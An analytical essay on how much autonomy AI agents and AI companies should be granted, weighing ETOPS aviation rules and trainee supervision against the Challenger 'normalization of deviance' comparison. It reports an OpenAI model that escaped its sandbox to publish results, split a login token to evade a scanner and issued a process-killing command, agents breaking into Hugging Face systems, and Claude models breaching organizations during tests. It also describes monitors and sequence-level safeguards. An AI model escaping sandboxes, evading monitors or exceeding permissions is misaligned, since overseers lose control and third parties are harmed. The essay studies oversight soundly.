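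Counting an agent's failures is a bigger obstacle than accumulating enough hours. Airlines around the world pool their engine-hours, and a widely used agent could complete 250,000 tasks far sooner than a new engine could run for 250,000 hours. An engine shutdown is obvious, and airlines have to report it. But if an agent changes how a tax is rounded, the change may go unnoticed for a year, and customers who do notice such changes have no common place to report them.

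Supervisors can also judge trainees more reliably than AI models. A supervisor who has taught fifty trainees knows roughly what a second-year can do, and a surgeon who can handle a ruptured appendix can nearly always handle a simple one. An agent may solve a difficult problem and then fail at one that looks easier, so a team needs evidence for each kind of task. Supervisors learn less from asking an agent "what if?" than from asking a trainee. An agent can give a perfect answer about lacking permission to open a file, then look for a way around the restriction when it actually lacks permission. A team learns more by removing the permission in a test and watching what the agent does.

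Early ETOPS is therefore a better guide for AI than the original 250,000-hour requirement. A new AI model can first go through deliberately difficult tests, with missing files, conflicting instructions and hostile web pages, and then a short, low-stakes trial. Some of these tests won't reproduce the conditions that matter, just as a few long test flights might not reveal a fatigue problem, so monitoring has to continue.

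The FAA describes its approach as "preclude and protect". Airlines try to avoid a diversion, but they also plan for one, with enough fuel, a suitable airport and trained pilots. A software team's equivalent of the airport is a state it can restore the system to. The team could extend an agent's autonomy in steps based on recovery time, starting with changes the team can undo in a minute and moving up to those that take an hour. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, so a good record on reversible work would be poor grounds for letting an agent send one.

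### Proposals for graded AI authority

Barkett and colleagues propose that an AI company should need positive evidence of safety before each new stage of deployment. In their view, a company that advances unless someone proves a failure has reversed the burden of proof, as NASA did. The people who can halt a release should also be independent of those who want to ship it. Each more capable generation needs its own evidence, because earlier deployments set a precedent but don't prove that the new system is safe.

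An agent's chance of promotion depends heavily on whether the team promotes by default or requires evidence first. Suppose an agent may move up a step if it fails on no more than 1% of changes, but it actually fails on 2%. A team that promotes agents unless something has gone wrong would have a 36% chance of promoting this one after 50 trial changes, and with no trials it would promote every agent. A team that requires 300 changes without a failure would promote this one about once in 430 attempts.

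About one time in four, the stricter team's demand for evidence would also hold back a much better agent, one that fails on 0.1% of changes, at least until it had run more trials. That is reasonable for the payment code but probably a waste of effort for draft release notes. If a company applied the rule to everything, people would soon look for ways around it.

Mateescu argues, from the user's side, that delegation is legitimate only if the user can suspend, change or revoke it. Clear limits, such as a spending cap or a list of decisions for which the agent must ask again, should keep the agent's authority within what the user understands. He also argues that delegation should preserve people's practical ability to supervise, because people lose skills they stop using. This ability matters when autonomy has to be reduced. A hospital can return a trainee to level 2 because the supervisor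 can still operate. A team that has read no code for two years may no longer be able to review the agent's work properly, even if its rules still allow it.

Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do before anyone builds it, have a related proposal. According to Pranav V and colleagues, Arora and colleagues suggest setting a "delegated-autonomy boundary" before deployment. The boundary defines what people may delegate, how much authority the agent has at each grade, and who oversees it. This would supply the first of the five features, a step defined in advance.

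Hedwig, the coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions, can also tighten oversight, which is an advantage. But it relies on the developer's approvals, and if the developer has been clicking "Approve" reflexively, the agent may mistake fatigue for earned trust. A separate person reviewing the record could notice this.

None of these proposals gives a figure comparable to 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. Without one, two companies could both claim positive evidence of safety after very different amounts of testing. The FAA could set its figures because it already knew roughly how often engines failed and what a failure could lead to. Few organizations know how often their coding agents fail, and the consequences of a failure vary from one task to the next.

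### OpenAI takes a model back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a reversal. The company had given a limited group of its staff access to a model that could work unattended for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

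In one test, staff asked the model to work on a public contest for training a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the contest's instructions, participants were supposed to submit results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. OpenAI reports that the model openly told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

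OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. Checking one action at a time would have missed the token, since each step could seem acceptable. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity and restored limited access.

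This history shows two of the shared features. OpenAI kept monitoring after it granted access, and it had a way to withdraw the model. Staff used it because of the sandbox escape, even though the upload did little harm. Starting with a limited group made both monitoring and withdrawal easier.

The evidence only partly supports this step. Replaying the original situations is a sensible way to test whether the repairs work, but OpenAI designed the repairs after studying those same incidents, so the test is less informative about new kinds of misbehavior. The company admits that the model doesn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions in a replay. It also doesn't report how many situations it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

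The "low severity" category also needs watching. In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out first. The possible damage may have been small, since the command could reach only one machine, but it was avoided by luck rather than by a safeguard. If staff get used to such near misses because they usually cause no harm, they could gradually start to classify worse events as low severity.

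OpenAI names nobody outside the company who could have refused the restoration, and describes no condition set beforehand that would have forced the pause. People inside the company stopped the model, but the same company built it, judged the repairs and decided when it was ready. Users make a similar decision when the monitor pauses a session. They can examine the session and let it continue if the alarm was false, and although they know the task best, they also want it finished.

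A limited release to staff doesn't restrict agents running in tests, either. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on another incident that July, in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

By 20 July, several weeks after it had begun restoring access, OpenAI had not observed any serious circumvention of its safeguards. It had made the first version deliberately conservative and was adjusting it to interrupt people less. The adjustment may well be right, since users learn to dismiss a monitor that raises too many false alarms. But removing an interruption is a new step, and OpenAI's observations came from the stricter version.

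Later safeguards also could not undo the disclosure. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but contest participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from a rival company's model, which had read the submission while another firm was testing the model.

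## Does the comparison with Challenger assume its conclusion?

OpenAI withdrew its long-running model, repaired it and let some staff use it again. Someone thinking of the space shuttle sees the unwanted actions that the new safeguards still missed as burned O-rings, while someone thinking of trainee doctors sees OpenAI as a supervisor who temporarily resumed direct supervision. Both know the same facts, so their verdicts come partly from the comparison each started with.

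### The argument in five statements

People who invoke Challenger rarely write the argument out. It runs roughly like this:

1. At NASA, people accepted departures from what they had expected of the boosters, partly because earlier flights had come home safely.
2. Accepting them was a mistake, and it led to the loss of Challenger.
3. People who build or use AI systems also accept departures from what they expected, partly because earlier work went well.
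4. The AI case resembles NASA's in whatever made the acceptance a mistake.
5. So the people who build or use AI systems are making the same mistake.

The history of the boosters supports statements 1 and 2, and anyone with access to an organization's logs can check statement 3. The dispute is about statement 4, which the events of 1986 cannot establish because it requires evidence about AI. A writer can hide the need for that evidence by wording statement 3 as "AI companies are normalizing deviance". That phrase already describes a mistake, so a reader who accepts it has accepted the conclusion.

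In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for a good argument from analogy. The first, prior association, is a clear connection in the familiar case between the features the two cases share and the feature one wants to infer. The second, potential for generalization, is reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would prevent it.

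The most common version of the comparison has trouble meeting Bartha's first requirement. Critics usually point to a team that reads a shrinking share of its agent's changes. But NASA did not cut the number of its launch reviews as the damage mounted. Reviewers in its four-tier process met before every flight and, as Vaughan puts it, "ratified" the pattern of flying with eroded O-rings. Over time, their idea of acceptable damage changed. A shrinking share of reviewed changes therefore has no close counterpart in the booster decisions, and NASA's history is not evidence that it leads to disaster.

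The comparison with Challenger fits much better when a team keeps finding stray edits it can't explain and carries on, or when programmers approve everything by reflex.

Whether the second requirement is met depends on the work. Nobody could undo the failure of a booster joint, but a team can easily repair a bad change to an internal reporting page, so it can find out by experiment which anomalies matter. The comparison with Challenger therefore fails for that kind of work, but this objection doesn't apply to an agent that can send payments.

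Those who favour trust also rely on an analogy. A manager sensibly supervises a new colleague less after some good months, and an agent resembles a new colleague, so the manager should supervise an agent less after some good months. This argument depends on its own version of statement 4, that an agent's good months predict its later work about as well as a colleague's do. Agents' uneven abilities give some reason to doubt this.

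### What the words already decide

The sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that groups create deviance by making rules, applying them to particular people and labelling those people as outsiders, so deviance isn't simply a property of what somebody does. He rejected simpler definitions, including one that equates deviance with distance from the average, which would make left-handed people and redheads deviant. A critic who calls a team deviant merely because it reads less code than it did last year is using the same kind of definition.

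Becker also observes that people enforce some rules only when a breach has certain consequences. In the America he was describing, neighbours seldom punished sex outside marriage, but reacted severely if the woman became pregnant. Similarly, NASA had recorded damage to the rings for years, but people began calling its handling of the problem "deviance" only after seven people had died.

He then asks whose rules they are. Only other Orthodox Jews mind if an Orthodox Jew breaks the dietary laws, but everyone has an interest in who practises medicine, so the state licenses doctors. A programmer at StrongDM, where nobody reads the code, may feel that Rehberger and other critics are judging the company by rules it never accepted. That defence works only for risks that the company alone bears. Customers who depend on the software for security have a stake in those rules, as patients do in medical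 licensing.

One can take Becker's view too far. Hot gas burned the O-rings whatever anyone called it, and he grants that deviance depends partly on the act itself. He suggests keeping "rule-breaking behavior" for the act and "deviant" for people whom others have labelled. But even "rule-breaking" says too much about a team that never had a rule. A fair description reports what people did, in terms that both sides would accept, and leaves the judgment for later:

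| Loaded phrase | Neutral description | What someone still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "They normalized deviance" | The agent edited files outside its task in 12 of 300 changes. The team investigated the first three cases and closed the other nine without comment. | Whether the first three investigations explained the other nine |
| "The agent earned their trust" | People checked 300 changes and found no anomaly. The team now reads one change in ten. | Whether 300 is enough, given what a failure would cost and how the new tasks differ |
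| "They let their guard down" | The share of changes that a person reads fell from 100% to 10% in March. | What the team knew in March, and which checks remained |

Calling an increase in autonomy "earned trust" prejudges the question as much as calling it "deviance" does, because it implies that the record was sufficient. "Erosion" is also a judgment, so writers should look at the evidence before using it.

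One of Vaughan's own definitions assumes a bad outcome. In *Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization*, she repeats her general definition of organizational deviance as something that departs from design goals, standards or expectations and "produces a suboptimal outcome". Under that definition, a departure that turns out well is not deviance, so anyone who collects cases of organizational deviance will find that all of them ended badly.

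### Cases chosen because they ended badly

The famous cases have a similar bias. Investigators write thousands of pages about an organization after a disaster, but hardly anyone writes that much about one that relaxed a rule without incident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they are well documented, and that the cases establish how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure".

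A hypothetical example shows how little such cases can reveal about risk. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies loosen their checks after a run of successes. If loosening makes no difference and 1% of all companies have a disaster, 9 of the 10 disasters will be at companies that loosened. If loosening makes a disaster ten times as likely, 1% against 0.1%, about 99% of disasters will be at companies that loosened. Someone who studies three disasters would find loosening in all three 73% of the time if it made no difference and 97% of the time if it raised the risk tenfold, so that finding is only about a third more likely in the second case. Under either assumption, 99% of the companies that loosened their checks had no disaster.

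A review of the research could in principle supply the missing successes. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases for "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization". They found 147 papers and kept 33, on industries such as oil and gas, aviation, rail and healthcare. They dropped papers whose text didn't refer to either idea. A study of airlines that safely extended their twin-engine flights over the ocean would be unlikely to appear in that search, since people who regard a change as a success don't call it normalization of deviance.

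Sedlar and colleagues list 13 of the 33 papers in their review as conceptual, meaning that they discuss the idea without new data. About a dozen analyse accidents, failures or legal claims. Only four used observations of people's ordinary work or interviews about it, and one of those was a study of tram collisions. The review lists none as comparing organizations that had an accident after relaxing a rule with others that relaxed it and had no accident.

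The review searched for papers that use the concept of normalization of deviance. That suited its purpose, which was to learn how researchers use the concept, and it didn't grade the quality of their evidence. But Barkett and colleagues cite it as finding "consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined", and take this as a sign that the dynamics belong to any organization that manages risk under competition. A search for papers that use the concept could hardly have found anything else. For nuclear power, the evidence is a single conceptual article.

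One of the studies of ordinary work is more useful than a study of another disaster would be. Anjum Naweed and colleagues watched and interviewed train drivers, and reported that the drivers' interpretation of signals had shifted over time in ways that let trains run faster but made them more likely to pass a stop signal without permission. A railway can count such events across all its drivers, including the great majority who never have a collision.

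*Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* recommends something similar for hospitals. When investigators find that staff skipped a step before a patient was harmed, they should first use sources such as electronic medical records to see how often staff skip it when nothing goes wrong. If nearly everyone skips it, doing so may still be dangerous, but it doesn't explain why this patient was harmed and the others weren't.

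The comparison with Challenger leaves out the risks that NASA accepted without disaster. Before every launch, engineers also accepted remaining risks in other shuttle parts. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, and most of the accepted risks never destroyed anything, though this doesn't make accepting the O-ring damage any wiser.

Sedlar and colleagues also cite a study by Robin Dillon and others, which found that NASA reported far more anomalies on early shuttle missions than on those shortly before each disaster. Dillon's team thinks people had grown used to anomalies instead of resolving them. They may be right, but reports would also fall if engineers were fixing faults, as they did with the shuttle's main engines, so the count alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

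Vaughan's research on couples, which she did before studying NASA, also covered only relationships that had ended. She interviewed people about their breakups and found that the partner who was left had often missed or explained away warning signs. Such a partner might say, "All relationships have trouble." People in lasting marriages say this too, and they're usually right.

Twin-engine airliners are well known as an example of extending authority in steps because the steps worked, so anyone who cites them in response to the Challenger comparison is also choosing a case by its outcome.

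### Vaughan's rules for comparing cases

Vaughan has thought harder about this than most people who borrow her phrase. Her method, analogical theorizing, compares similar events in very different settings. Her three main cases were couples who were separating, NASA, and Revco, a drugstore chain that defrauded Ohio's welfare department of more than half a million dollars by double billing.

Under the rules, a researcher may pick a case because it seems to resemble another, and may loosely sort the material under headings taken from the earlier case. But the researcher must explain the new case by itself before comparing it, in enough detail for differences to show up. Those differences may show that the case is not an example of what the researcher thought. Vaughan, for instance, picked Challenger as a case of misconduct and had to give that up.

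She applies the rules to ideas as well as events. She took from the economist Michael Spence's work on how employers read job applicants the idea that people judge by signals because getting full information is impractical. She used it to explain how Revco's false claims got past a computerized spot check. Her study of couples showed that signals could be weak, mixed or routine, and she found the same pattern at NASA. The idea had then held up in three settings that had little else in common.

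Nobody has published an account of an AI company's decisions that meets these rules. Such an account would go through the releases in order and establish what each person knew at the time, which anomalies they had seen and why they went ahead. It would need internal records like those a presidential commission forced NASA to hand over. Without them, a comparison has to start from the disasters and look for similarities, which Vaughan warns against.

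### Four mechanisms, from the disasters to the laboratories

Barkett and colleagues make the most sustained attempt so far to apply the concept to AI companies, and by their own account the first. They draw four mechanisms from the research on disasters and look for each in the companies that build the most capable models:

| Mechanism | How it works | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI companies |
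|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety work comes to look like delay, and those who want to wait have to prove danger | Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so a test that might hold up a release becomes an obstacle |
| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Companies treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence that their models are safe |
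| Structural secrecy | Warnings get lost or lose their force as they move through an organization | Safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and different information |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Overseers grow close to the people they oversee | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

Each disaster mainly illustrates one or two of these. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor. Barkett and colleagues link this to years of informal workarounds that staff had never reported or analysed. Most people explain the accident through the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that very complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail whatever anyone does. Barkett and colleagues call the two explanations complementary, which is reasonable, but a case that another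 theory explains equally well is weak support for theirs.

The 737 MAX is a closer comparison. Boeing's MCAS software, which pushed the nose of the plane down, began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing widened its authority during development and let it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed and found acceptable.

The evidence that AI companies resemble NASA is uneven. On production pressure, Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical to what occurred at NASA". Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2014 to 2018, before today's models existed, and one of them is a mathematical model of a race. These works give reasons to expect pressure on companies, but they don't document anyone in a release meeting having to prove a model was dangerous.

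As evidence of structural secrecy, they point to safety researchers who left publicly, including Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work until May 2024. But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, so they evidently knew his view, whereas NASA's top managers didn't know how bad the joint was. His departure is therefore hardly evidence of secrecy, though it may be evidence that OpenAI's leaders made a poor choice.

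Their claim about oversight has the strongest support, since anyone can read the companies' policies and see who wrote them. But "erosion" is an odd word for it, because AI companies had hardly any independent oversight to begin with, whereas Boeing's regulator had real authority and gave part of it away.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the analogy. They write that the departures, the revised policies and the gap between benchmarks and real safety all fit normalization, and "are also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They offer no conclusive evidence, because the full record exists only after the failure. They also concede that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They reply that awareness isn't enough while the structures stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

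They still assume their conclusion in two places. Their abstract states that the "pre-disaster period of AI development is still underway", which only makes sense if a disaster is coming. They also suggest that the difference between AI and a rocket joint, whose damage engineers could measure, if anything heightens the concern, because people can't correct what they can't see. This may be true of AI, but if both the similarities and the differences count as reasons for concern, no result of the comparison could favour AI.

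### A test for learning

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish learning from the normalization of deviance. They would collect successive versions of companies' safety policies and check when they were revised. They expect revisions to follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance. They also expect normalization to make the language more permissive and entrench the provisions for adjusting to competitors, whereas learning should lead companies to qualify or strengthen the thresholds at which a model's abilities call for more protection.

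The idea is good because it uses public documents and could come out either way. As it stands, it has three weaknesses.

A single policy revision soon after a rival's release is weak evidence of normalization. If rivals release an important model about once a month, at irregular intervals, a revision made for unrelated reasons has a 63% chance of falling within 30 days after a release. Even if companies that were normalizing deviance always revised their policies in that window, one such revision would favour normalization by only about 1.6 to 1, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 62%. Five such revisions in a row would favour it by about 10 to 1.

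Learning can also justify looser rules. If a company drops a safeguard that has never caught anything, Barkett and colleagues would presumably count the new text as more permissive, and so as a sign of normalization. Treating every relaxation this way would again assume the conclusion. Whoever codes the text needs to look at the evidence the company had when it relaxed the rule.

The third is that a competitor's conduct can be safety information. Suppose two developers each account for half of all use of powerful models, and the rival's models carry twice the risk. If the careful developer pauses, the risk from its half disappears, but each user who switches to the rival adds twice the risk they did before. The pause therefore lowers total risk if fewer than half of them switch and raises it if more than half do. So a company could loosen a promise in response to a competitor because it honestly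 wants to reduce risk, or it could use this argument as an excuse, and no one could tell which from the dates alone.

### Anthropic gives up a promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable, is an obvious document to try the test on. The first version, in 2023, included a pledge to pause if the safeguards fell behind. A complete rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

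Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also wrote that the science of evaluating models had not kept up, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that governments had been slow to act and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping model training at Anthropic wouldn't help anyone. In place of the pledge, the company promised regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals.

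The critics' best argument is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, since a company far ahead can pause without losing much. If the pledge lapses whenever the race is tight, it no longer binds the company when it is most needed. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the openness of the new reports but told Time he worried that danger could now build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm, which is the worry people express with the phrase "normalization of deviance."

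Judged by the policy's wording, the test supports normalization. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward catastrophe. The October 2024 version let it consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic said so publicly. In 2026, rivals' position became part of the ordinary condition for pausing. Provisions for competition became more entrenched with each revision, as Barkett and colleagues predict.

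Anthropic's reasons were mixed. It cited both its rivals and the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities, which is safety information. But that difficulty is at least as good a reason for more caution, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has no new evidence that going ahead is safe.

Anthropic didn't claim to have such evidence, so its case differs from NASA's in an important way. The booster engineers came to believe that the damage was acceptable, whereas Anthropic continued to describe the risks as serious and argued that stopping unilaterally wouldn't reduce them. It changed its policy publicly and didn't rely on earlier releases having gone well. Of the four mechanisms, production pressure and the lack of an independent overseer are plainly present, since competition was the stated reason and nobody outside could veto the change. The other two are hard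 to find in this decision. "Anthropic gave up a burdensome promise because of its competitors" describes the critics' objection more accurately than "Anthropic normalized deviance". The second description would fit if successive Risk Reports recorded the same unexplained danger and the company gradually stopped treating it as a reason for concern.

Later that year Anthropic did stop some of its work. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial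 and reward.

Anthropic's pause looks like learning, because the company tightened its practice when it had new safety information. It also shows that a company can pause without a standing pledge to do so. But the pause covered part of the training for a few weeks, while the old pledge could have held back a whole model for as long as the safeguards were missing, at a much greater loss to the company. OpenAI had also announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. A company loses less ground by pausing when a rival pauses too, so Anthropic's pause is weak evidence of what it would do if its rivals kept going.

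The rewrite and the pause are conflicting evidence from one company within about six months, too little to show whether Anthropic is generally learning or normalizing. But Anthropic did remove a written commitment to pause, for reasons that included competition, and it gave no evidence that the danger had fallen. Anyone who relied on that commitment has reason to rely less on similar ones, whether they call the change learning or normalizing.

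### Where to look

Vaughan says an idea taken from another case should serve as what the sociologist Herbert Blumer called a "sensitizing concept", which suggests where to look without determining what one will find. Used this way, the comparison with Challenger only supplies questions, so it doesn't have to assume anything about AI.

NASA's history suggests examining every event that an organization once logged as a problem and now logs as routine, and asking what people learned in between. It also suggests comparing an engineer's own notes on a warning with the summary given to the person approving the release, to see what was left out. A third check is to ask who has to prove what before a release. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections formally and answer them in writing, which would leave evidence about who had to prove what. They also recommend having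 people write down, before a release, a plausible chain of decisions that could lead to failure.

These questions can have reassuring answers. Engineers may have reclassified an anomaly because they found and fixed its cause, and the summary may have left out only unimportant details. A small software team can start with its log of stray edits. If someone investigated the agent's third unrequested change to the login page but no one investigated the ninth, the team should be able to say what it had learned by then.
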